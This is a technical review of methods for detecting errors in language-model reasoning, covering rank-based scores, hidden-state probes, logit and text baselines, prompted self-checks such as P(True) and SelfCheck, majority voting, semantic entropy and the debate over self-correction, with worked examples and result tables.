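### Self-Indicator: a score without training

Liu and colleagues built a detector, Self-Indicator, that uses neither labels nor training. It measures how complicated the relation is between a problem and its solution. They reason that a correct solution follows a few key patterns in the problem, while a wrong one also makes irrelevant connections, which complicate the relation.

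Suppose the problem has N tokens and the solution M tokens. The detector takes the hidden state of every token at layer 26, writing n₁ to n_N for the problem and h₁ to h_M for the solution, and fills a matrix R that has a row for each solution token and a column for each problem token:

Rᵢⱼ = hᵢ · nⱼ

Each entry is the product of two vectors, which is large when they point in similar directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If every row is a multiple of the first, the rank is 1. Real hidden states contain noise, which would push the exact rank close to its maximum, so Liu and colleagues compute the singular values of the matrix, which give the strength of each independent pattern, and count only those above a threshold δ:

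score = (number of singular values of R above δ) / M

They do this twice, once with the question before the answer and once with the answer before the question, and add the two scores. A lower total suggests that the answer is correct. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the answer's hidden states reflect both texts in the first order, and the question's hidden states do in the second.

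To choose an answer, the method samples K solutions, sorts them from the lowest score to the highest, and gives the one in position k a vote of

1 + 0.5 × (K − k)

With five solutions, the votes are 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, from the lowest score to the highest. If the two solutions with the lowest scores give the answer 12 and the other three give 15, 12 wins by 5.5 to 4.5, although a simple majority would have chosen 15.

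Liu and colleagues first tested the score on pairs of solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They kept problems that a model got wrong at first and then solved within two more attempts. The right solution had the lower score in 72.4% of the pairs for LLaMA2-13B and 78.3% for LLaMA3-70B, where guessing would give 50%. These results use the best of six thresholds they tried. With only the question-first order, the figures were 67.7% and 75.5%. When LLaMA2-13B was used to score solutions written by GPT-3.5, the right solution had the lower score in 79.2% of the pairs. Both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty cannot explain these results.

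A solution's length can affect its score. The rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows or columns, so if a problem has 60 tokens, a solution of 200 tokens scores at most 0.30 in each order and one of 300 tokens at most 0.20. This lower maximum alone tends to make long solutions look better. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on pairs of solutions whose lengths differed by less than 50 or 75 tokens. The accuracy for LLaMA2-13B, the only model in this control, stayed above 65% as long as the threshold δ was 1 or less. They warn that a larger threshold can reverse the result, but they set δ to 1.75 in their voting experiments.

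The abstract reports gains of more than 8% for the weighted vote compared with a single answer. Any vote over five sampled solutions has an advantage over a single answer, so the fair comparison is with a simple majority vote over five samples. The table gives accuracies in per cent, including those on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Generator | Dataset | One answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
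|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | GSM8K | 44.6 | 48.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | MATH | 10.6 | 15.1 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA3-70B | GSM8K | 92.7 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| LLaMA3-70B | MATH | 49.1 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 83.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | MATH | 48.2 | 55.2 | 56.9 |

The detector itself adds about 2 points on MATH and less than 1 on GSM8K. On a third dataset, AIME24, the weighted vote beat the majority vote by about 3 points for each model, which is one extra problem out of 30. Liu and colleagues also write that their vote beats the majority for every number of samples from one to five, but with one sample the two methods must return the same answer, so any difference there is noise.

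The mathematical argument for the method uses a much simplified model with a single attention layer and no softmax. If training has worked perfectly, the vector of each token in a correct solution is a weighted combination of the vectors before it. The attention weights depend on a low-rank matrix, so R has a fixed rank v however long the solution is. In a wrong solution, every token after some point is assumed to be unrelated to the problem. Each of these tokens adds an independent row to R, which raises its rank.

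Parts of this argument do not hold. Liu and colleagues give the expected rank for a wrong solution as v plus the smaller of N and the number of unrelated tokens. If v is 20, the problem has 60 tokens and 50 solution tokens are unrelated, the formula gives 70, which is impossible for a matrix with 60 columns. This error is easy to fix, because the rank stops rising at N and stays above v. The division by length is a bigger problem, because the proof doesn't cover it. With v at 20, a correct solution of 100 tokens scores 0.20. A wrong solution of 300 tokens, 30 of them unrelated, has a rank of 50 and scores 0.17, so the detector would rank the wrong solution above the correct one.

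The assumption about wrong solutions is the weakest part. Many mistakes are closely related to the problem, including the one Liu and colleagues use as their illustration. The problem asks how many people have heard a rumour, "not including Sam", and the model gives those words too much attention and subtracts one person too many. There is also no reason why the equations for a correct solution should fail for a wrong one that the model is equally likely to write. The theory is about text that the model has learned to predict well, and that text may be wrong. The evidence for Self-Indicator is therefore its accuracy on pairs, which suggests a real but modest signal that depends on the threshold.

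### Probes on long reasoning

Reasoning models write long traces in which they often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct. They split each trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, had another model extract and grade the answer in each piece, and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. For a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, the probes had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes' predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 0.01 and 0.14 across six models and four datasets.

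Transfer followed the pattern that Orgad and colleagues had found. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to AIME problems with an AUROC of 0.81, matching a probe trained on AIME itself, but its calibration error there was 0.31. A user applying this probe to harder problems could keep its ranking but would need a new threshold.

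The probes could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. On MATH, the probes' accuracy was about 65% after the first tenth of an attempt, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. Some of the early signal may only reflect the difficulty of the problem, which is visible from the start. Still, when Zhang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as a probe rated an intermediate answer as very likely correct, the model wrote up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

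Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, train a larger reader, with about 2 million parameters, to pick the best of several solutions. It takes the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, passes the sequence through a small transformer, averages the results and returns one score s. For training, they sample 64 solutions to each problem and minimise

log(1 + e^−(s_right − s_wrong))

averaged over all pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. The reader thus gets no credit for recognising hard problems. At test time it chooses among eight solutions. It matched or beat a text-based verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and dataset. A text-based verifier with 7 billion parameters was about equal on GSM8K but remained ahead on harder mathematics.

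The hidden-state reader needs a fair amount of labelled data. For the smallest generator on GSM8K, increasing the training set from 25 problems to 500 raised the AUROC among solutions to the same problem from 0.612 to 0.716, and the accuracy of the chosen answers from 83.4% to 86.2%. Even then, this kind of reader misses many right answers. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight solutions to each MATH problem, at least one was right for 87.1% of the problems, but Li and Zhu's reader picked a right one for only 56.8%, compared with 52.3% for the text-based verifier.

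How well a reader detects errors depends on which part of the trace it uses. Li and Zhu tested a 4-billion-parameter model that deliberates at length before writing a solution. The reader's AUROC was 0.672 when it used both the deliberation steps and the final solution, and 0.884 when it used only the final solution. They suggest that states in the middle of the deliberation often reflect mistakes that the model later corrects. Including the deliberation made little difference to the chosen answers (86.3% against 87.0% were right), but a user who wants to flag errors would notice the drop in AUROC.

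Li and Zhu also trained a reader of about the same size on the text alone. Its AUROC was 0.519, close to guessing, and they conclude that the advantage comes from the hidden states. But the comparison favors the hidden states, because the text reader had to learn to read mathematics from scratch from the sampled solutions, while the hidden states came from a model that had already learned this from a vast amount of text. A better test would use a text reader with similar training, or signals that the generator itself outputs.

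### What the logits already contain

Villuri and colleagues compared the probe with the logit margin in their yes-or-no test, where each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or a swap of two names. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.076 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, which answered YES to everything, and by only 0.008 in the model with 8 billion.

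Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy to about 82%, close to the 81% reached by moving the threshold. Without the examples, the model's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, on the YES side. The examples brought the average almost exactly to zero but changed the ranking of the conclusions by margin much less.

The probe's score also partly reflects how odd an altered conclusion can sound even without the premises. When the researchers removed the premises from the input, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a probe with the full input. The difference was largest for conclusions that used the same words in different roles, where the probe without premises scored 0.592 and the full-input probe scored 0.915. The full-input probe must therefore have used the premises.

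The margin does not always come so close to the probe. Villuri and colleagues also asked models where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, with false positions that looked just like true ones. With only two or three moves, the small model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587, while the probe reached 0.704. In another test, models had to reply with an arbitrary letter instead of YES or NO. The margin of a 4-billion-parameter model then had an AUROC as low as 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Changing the threshold cannot fix that, but a few labelled examples would show that the sign needs reversing.

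*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap on factual questions. The researchers measure a model's knowledge of a fact by collecting many possible answers to a question, pairing each right answer with each wrong one, and counting the pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. For example, they asked Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model, which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus (BMW makes an engine also called the B58). They illustrate the result with two right and four wrong answers, which form eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and a linear probe ranked all eight.

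They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. On average, the probe ranked 40% more pairs correctly than the best score based on output probabilities, which was always P(True). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues found cannot explain the gap, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order of the answers.

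Training may account for part of the probe's advantage over P(True). The probe was trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions on the same four subjects (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), while P(True) received no training. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't test a trained combination of the output scores. Both studies could still be right, because their tasks differ. To judge whether a conclusion follows, the model can use the premises in its prompt, and a direct question brings out most of the result. Rare facts have to come from the model's memory, and P(True) may bring out less of what is stored there.

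*Inside-Out* reports that a probe can sometimes recognize a right answer that the model never writes. For 56% of the questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the list by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no right sample. Some of these cases are due to luck, since a random score would put the right answer first once in 51 tries if there were 50 wrong ones. The finding is of little use for choosing among samples, because in these cases the samples don't include the right answer. When the probe picked from the 1,000 samples, accuracy averaged 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's greedy answer and 22.0% for a majority vote.

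### What the text already contains

Like the logits, simple features of the text can rival a probe. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, many of the errors were visible as fragments, and ten such features matched or beat a probe. The gap was widest when two language models graded the answers. For the generator with 4 billion parameters, the text features then had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe.

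Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, repeated the comparison on long reasoning traces, where errors are less obvious. They used two reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. Their text baseline used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or went back on a step. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while the probe had 0.81 for both. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must lead by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this probe's lead was smaller. However, the lead was statistically clear, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved the baseline's performance. The probe is therefore worth using where the hidden states are already available.

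Unlike those two studies, Kirin's test on logic puzzles compared two answers to the same question. It used a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The probe scored 74% on 73 pairs, no better than a word-frequency classifier. A larger text model that Kirin trained for the task scored 72%.

Kirin also found a likely reason for the result. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the model reached the wrong answer sooner than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of these pairs but in only 52% of the rest, which is close to chance. It may therefore have detected that the model was reaching an answer early, rather than that its reasoning contained a mistake. On grade-school mathematics, where speed no longer helped identify the wrong answer, the probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs. With a second version of the model, it was right in 57% of 102 logic-puzzle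 pairs. Neither result is clearly different from 50%, so the effect has so far been shown in only one model and on one kind of puzzle.

Kirin's paper also shows how easily a comparison with text features can go wrong. Earlier versions combined a handful of text features with 24,576 numbers from the hidden states before compressing them all. The text features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe relied almost entirely on the hidden states. Kirin corrected this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the text features afterwards.

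### Finding the step that went wrong

A probe that flags a whole solution does not show where the solution failed. To find that point, Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue from many places in a wrong solution, estimated its chance of still reaching the right answer from each place, and looked for the step after which that chance never rose above 10%. Some solutions have no such step, because the model had practically no chance from the start or could have recovered right up to the end.

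The step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through a solution for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A simple baseline, the length rule, therefore always guesses the same fraction of the solution's length. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the smaller model to locate the step, and counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps. The probe didn't beat the length rule in any of ten runs, but an average of five probes did under one of two training settings. For the larger model, they tested only a probe that estimates the chance of success at each step, and it did worse than the length rule in every run.

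Even the plain error detector missed many of these solutions. For the larger model, it gave at least an even chance of being right to 81% of the wrong solutions that contained a fatal step, compared with 47% of those from which the model could have recovered until the end. This is partly due to the cut-off of 0.5, because most solutions in the data were right and a calibrated probe therefore seldom gives any solution less than an even chance. The difference between the two kinds of failure also depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe on the same layers, trained on the estimated chances of success, rated the solutions with a fatal step as more suspect than the recoverable ones.

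Flaws in the experiment may also partly explain the failure to locate the step. In about half of the solutions, the researchers recorded the hidden state for the final step at a token from an earlier step. The labels were also noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each place. Subhnil and colleagues think the labels are the bigger problem, because averaging several probes helped in one setting, which suggests that each probe had picked up something beyond length.

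## Asking the model to check itself or answer again

Prompted checks work on commercial models as well as open ones, and most need no labelled answers. The user can ask the model to judge its answer, or have it answer the question again and see whether the answers agree. Agreement is a useful signal, but it is known to miss errors that the model repeats. Asking for a judgement is more contentious, because models have often judged their solutions correct regardless of what they contained.

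### Asking for a number or a verdict

The most direct check is to ask the model how confident it is and use the figure it writes as the score. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried training models to state how confidently they could answer a question, in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would help the models do this for new kinds of question, but they saw no major gain in early trials and moved on to another method. A figure given before the answer can reflect only the question, and a scale with eleven values produces many tied scores. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) summarises later studies, which found that the reliability of stated confidence depends strongly on how the request is worded and how researchers extract the figure.

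P(True) avoids the ties by reading a probability. Kadavath and colleagues sample an answer, then start a new prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The prompt breaks off just where the model would name its choice, and the probability of "(A)" at that point is the score. The model doesn't have to write anything. Phalod adds up the probabilities of common spellings of each word and computes

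P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False)

where ℓ_True and ℓ_False are the combined logits for the two words. P(True) is thus a logit margin squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. It ranks answers exactly as the margin does and, like the margin, can approve everything at a fixed threshold.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. With examples, answers that scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than the model's answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are answers it already rates as plausible.

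The same study improved P(True) by showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them. If the question is who the third US president was, and the five samples name Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, the samples give the model some evidence against Monroe. This helped considerably on questions with short answers and less on code and word problems. Part of the gain may come from how often each answer appears among the samples, which the user could count without asking the model anything more.

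### Testing the answer against the question

Backward verification assumes the answer is right and checks whether the facts in the question follow from it. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, sample several candidate answers and have the model rewrite each one, together with the question, as a statement. They then hide one number in the question, add the statement, and ask the model for the missing number. They repeat this several times for each number, count how often the model recovers the original, and select the candidate with the most matches. For questions without numbers, they ask the model whether all the conditions and the proposed conclusion can be true together.

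One of their examples shows how the method can go wrong. Dana worked 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday for $13 an hour, and the question is how much Dana earned at the weekend. The right answer is $169. From that answer, the model can work backwards to the 10, the 3 and the 13, but not the 9, because Friday's hours don't affect the answer. Suppose another candidate answer is $286, which wrongly includes Friday. If the model makes the same mistake when it works backwards, it can recover all four numbers, and the wrong answer gets the higher score.

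Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, object more generally that a correct solution often doesn't allow every condition to be recovered, which restricts the method to simple problems. For the stronger of two OpenAI models, the backward check also added little to a majority vote. Weng and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% with a single solution to 65.1% with the check, but adding the check to a majority vote raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.3%.

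### Breaking the check into parts

Asking a model to check a whole solution at once works badly. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions from each of six datasets, asking whether the reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, the model approved 98% of the valid solutions but flagged only 4% of the flawed ones. Adding two worked examples to the prompt made little difference except on date questions, where the model then flagged 26% of the flawed solutions.

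Deductive Verification has the model check each step of a solution while seeing only what that step requires, because irrelevant statements may distract it. The generator must first list and number the facts in the question. It then numbers each step of its solution and names the earlier statements that the step uses. The checker sees one step at a time, with only the statements it cites, and has to end its analysis with "yes" or "no". A step may rely on common knowledge without citing it, but should fail if that knowledge is wrong, for example if the step gives November 29 days.

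A solution passes only if every step does. This catches some solutions that reach the right answer by accident. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 had to compare the chance of rolling more than 3 on a die with the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row. It calculated one third and one twelfth instead of one half and one quarter, but the difference was still the correct 25 percentage points. However, longer valid solutions are more likely to be rejected by mistake. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps and these mistakes are independent, a valid ten-step solution passes only about 60% of the time.

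SelfCheck needs no special format and is more lenient. Miao and colleagues illustrate it with a problem whose fourth step correctly arrives at 6x = x² + y². The next step completes the square and gets (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, which is wrong. SelfCheck then runs its four stages, each in a separate prompt:

1. The model describes in one sentence what the step was meant to do, which here is to rewrite the equation in the standard form of a circle.
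2. It names the earlier steps and facts that the step depends on, here only the fourth step.
3. It does the step again from those facts, without seeing the original, and finds a circle with centre (3, 0) and radius 3.
4. It compares the two versions and replies that the new one supports the original, contradicts it, or isn't directly related to it.

The score for a whole solution is

w = 2σ(−c − 0.3u)

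where c is the number of contradicted steps and u the number with an unrelated result. A solution with no failures scores 1. One unrelated result lowers the score to 0.85, one contradiction to 0.54, and two contradictions to 0.24. A long solution has more chances to fail, so the score also partly reflects length.

Miao and colleagues tested SelfCheck on 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MathQA dataset, with GPT-3.5 as both solver and checker. They averaged the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Judging the whole solution at once scored 55.0%, judging each step in a single prompt 57.2%, and SelfCheck 66.7%. A version of SelfCheck that kept the first two stages but then asked directly about errors scored 63.1%, so much of the improvement comes from isolating the relevant facts and less from redoing the step.

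In another experiment, the researchers sampled two solutions per question and gave more weight to the one with the higher SelfCheck score. This can affect the result only when exactly one solution is right. Their accuracies imply that SelfCheck picked the right one in 61% of these cases on GSM8K, 70% on MathQA and 59% on MATH when GPT-3.5 checked itself. When GPT-4 checked itself, the figures were 48%, 74% and 67%. When GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's solutions, they were 62%, 76% and 55%. Miao and colleagues think that a different model does well as a checker on the easier datasets because its mistakes overlap less with the solver's. The GSM8K comparison is weak evidence for this because it rests on only about 41 questions.

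Chain-of-Verification also hides the original answer, but it checks facts and calculations instead of steps. The model reads its response and writes questions about the claims the response relies on. It answers each question separately, without seeing the response, and then judges the response against these answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of check with an ordinary prompt that shows the model its full response. The results were pooled across eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Hiding the response raised recall, the share of wrong answers that the check flags, only from 55% to 59%, and didn't change specificity, the share of right answers it leaves alone.

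### Answering again

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples several answers and picks the most common one. The share of samples that agree with it serves as a confidence score. This works when answers have a standard form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. It is less suited to tasks with many right answers, because the votes can split among them.

SelfCheckGPT, which has no connection to SelfCheck, applies the idea to longer text by comparing each sentence of a response with all the further samples. Suppose a biography gives its subject's birth year as 1912, and of five new samples, one supports this sentence and four contradict it. If each contradiction counts as 1 and each supporting sample as 0, the sentence's score averages 0.8. Because each sentence gets its own score, the method can flag one false claim in an otherwise accurate paragraph. The premise is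 that a model reproduces facts it has learned but produces different details each time it guesses.

Semantic entropy puts two sampled answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. The entropy is

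−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 (−1 × ln 1) when they all have the same meaning to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning.

The score is zero whether those ten identical answers are right or wrong, so no threshold can detect a self-consistent error, one that the model repeats in every sample. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the model always gives the same answer. If it gives one answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 35% of trials.

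Entropy and the size of the majority can also rank questions differently by how suspect they are. A split of five against five has an entropy of 0.69 nats, lower than the 0.90 for a split of six, three and one, even though its leading answer has less support. Both measures score the question as a whole. To judge a single answer, the user has to check the size of its group or compare it with the other samples, as SelfCheckGPT does.

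In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) sampled 200 solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro to a problem from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The correct answer, 601, appeared once, while 124 solutions gave the answer 1. More samples would only have confirmed the wrong answer, because voting converges on the answer the model is most likely to give. Across the whole exam, a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than one over 50.

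### The dispute over self-checking

By 2023, several papers had reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. Huang and colleagues responded with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). According to *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025), the study by Huang and colleagues put models through two rounds of self-correction on mathematics, common-sense and factual questions and tracked which answers changed. Without an outside signal, revision often made the results worse.

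Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then surveyed the conflicting results in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompted models could correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. Self-correction did work on tasks with reliable outside feedback and on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers split into parts that can be checked separately. Some of the positive results came from unfair tests, in which researchers used the correct answer to guide the revision or started with a weak prompt that was easy to improve on. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback, which makes self-correction largely a problem of detecting errors.

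Stechly and colleagues measured that bottleneck on problems where a program can check any solution exactly. In Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to assign colours so that no two connected points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to find a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, its criticism went into the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, a program checked each solution and returned only whether it was right or wrong. The table gives accuracy on 100 problems per task, followed by GPT-4's error rates as a checker in a separate test.

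| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks | Majority of 15 | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 6% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 14% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 42% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

The fall in graph colouring occurred because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions, and the loop then replaced them with worse ones. Of the 30 solutions that GPT-4 accepted, 25 were wrong, so an accepted solution was less likely to be right than one picked at random. Its overall accuracy as a checker was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every solution.

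The results for the other tasks don't show that self-checking is generally unhelpful. The drop in Game of 24 was only two puzzles. In Blocksworld, self-checking raised accuracy by 15 points. The separate test shows why, since 67% of the solutions GPT-4 accepted were right, compared with 31% of all solutions. GPT-4's error rates in checking Game of 24 solutions were also fairly low, but that test included many easier puzzles. If the same rates held for the 100 hard ones, where a first attempt is right only 5% of the time, GPT-4 would accept about four right solutions and ten wrong ones.

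A large part of the gain from using the program came from giving the model many attempts and checking them with a detector that never makes a mistake. The quality of the program's feedback mattered little. Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times, with no criticism, and stopped when the program accepted a solution. Accuracy was 42% on Game of 24, 44% on graph colouring, 72% on Blocksworld and 14% on Mystery Blocksworld, in each case higher than with 15 rounds of simple right-or-wrong feedback.

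The dispute rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is true of many mathematical problems, and Kadavath and colleagues saw a sign of it in language models, whose self-evaluation improved with size. Stechly and colleagues doubt that it applies to these models. They argue that if a model answers by retrieving something similar to what it has read, the number of steps in a proper check is a poor guide to how well the model can do it. Their graph-colouring results fit this view, since the model checked colourings poorly even though a program can easily compare the colours at each end of every line.

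Zhao and colleagues responded differently, by doing far more checking. They sampled 200 solutions to each problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the solution right or wrong. The average of these verdicts became the solution's score. If the three best solutions scored within 5% of one another but disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. In each comparison, it looked for the points where the two solutions diverged and judged which solution was right at those points.

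The table gives the number of problems solved. LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions.

| Test | Problems | One answer | Majority of 200 | Checks alone | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 200 | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, thousands of separate checks per problem did slightly worse than a majority vote, and adding comparisons between solutions put the method ahead. The checks were approving too much, since the three best solutions had an average score of nearly 90%. A disagreement between two solutions shows the model where an error might be, which makes the error much easier to find than when the model checks one solution alone. Comparisons added less on the reasoning questions, where the checks alone were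 already well ahead of the vote.

The method also found the solution that voting missed on the AIME problem. The single correct solution scored 0.98, while no solution with the popular answer, 1, scored above 0.36. But a solution with another wrong answer, 6, scored 0.76, so a user who accepted every solution above 0.5 would have accepted that one too. Ranking solutions to one problem requires less accurate scores than deciding whether to trust a single answer.

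This difference in use partly reconciles the two studies. Stechly and colleagues keep or reject each solution on one verdict, so a checker biased towards rejection can ruin the result. Zhao and colleagues rank solutions by the average of many verdicts. Averaging reduces random mistakes, and ranking cancels any bias that affects all solutions equally. They also used a newer model and different problems. But their approach takes an extremely large amount of computation, and each accuracy figure comes from a single run.

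Zhao and colleagues, who don't claim that models are naturally good checkers, gave difficult cases from their experiments to other models with a plain prompt. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 69% and also approved all the right ones. When the models saw a right and a wrong solution together, GPT-4o identified the right one 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and o1-preview 85% of the time. All these models date from 2024, but the large difference between them is a reason not to apply results from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to current systems without a new test.

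### When a single check is worth having

Phalod tested in May 2026 whether a self-check adds anything to the probabilities a model has already computed. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and from TruthfulQA. Phalod took the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer. The self-check was P(True) for that answer. One baseline used the same average as a confidence score. Another used the total log-probability of each option, without dividing by length. The table gives AUROCs.

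| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-check | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
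| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, the self-check was clearly the best ranking signal for three of the models. When Qwen-7B answered only the highest-scoring half of the questions, its error rate was 12.1% with the self-check, 36.2% with the average and 14.8% with the total. On TruthfulQA, the total did better than the self-check for every model. Qwen-7B's error rate when answering half of those questions was 35.1% with the self-check and 25.7% with the total.

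Phalod suggests, only as an interpretation, that a model may notice that its reasoning is fragile but not that a fluent misconception is false. The design leaves room for other explanations. The answers selected by the total are not always the ones the self-check judged, so the two columns cover slightly different errors. The answers to be checked also came from a scoring rule rather than the model's own choice among the options, so some of the errors the self-check caught on ARC may have come from that rule. The two models with poor results on ARC got only about 28% of its questions right, barely above guessing among four options, so they had little knowledge to check answers with.

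Samanta and colleagues tested whether a model can find the step where its reasoning went wrong. The 2023 paper *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* had concluded from its experiments that models can't. Samanta and colleagues had models write one step per paragraph, each with a single observation, calculation or deduction, and then name the first step that the problem and earlier steps didn't justify. For comparison, models read the same reasoning as continuous text and quoted the faulty passage. Samanta and colleagues used the verdict of three Claude models as the reference answer. All three chose the same step in 68% of cases.

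The models named the first faulty step, or an earlier one, in 36% to 90% of solutions written as separate steps and in 17% to 67% of those written as continuous text. Naming an earlier step counts as a success because it leaves no error in the part the model keeps. Larger models named the exact step more often. When a model restarted from an error-free beginning, it was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as when it kept the error. The researchers gave the models only solutions known to be wrong, so the method is useful after a detector has flagged an answer, but the results don't show that a model can detect which answers are wrong.

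When the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer needed correcting over repeated rounds, recall rose but specificity fell sharply. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models become less able to recognise correct answers. Selection probably accounts for part of the decline, because right answers that pass the check leave the loop, and later rounds contain a growing share of questions on which the model has already raised a false alarm. The first round would give a better estimate of a check's ordinary false-alarm rate.

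Across all rounds, the loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and changed 3.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that initially answered more than about 73% of questions correctly.

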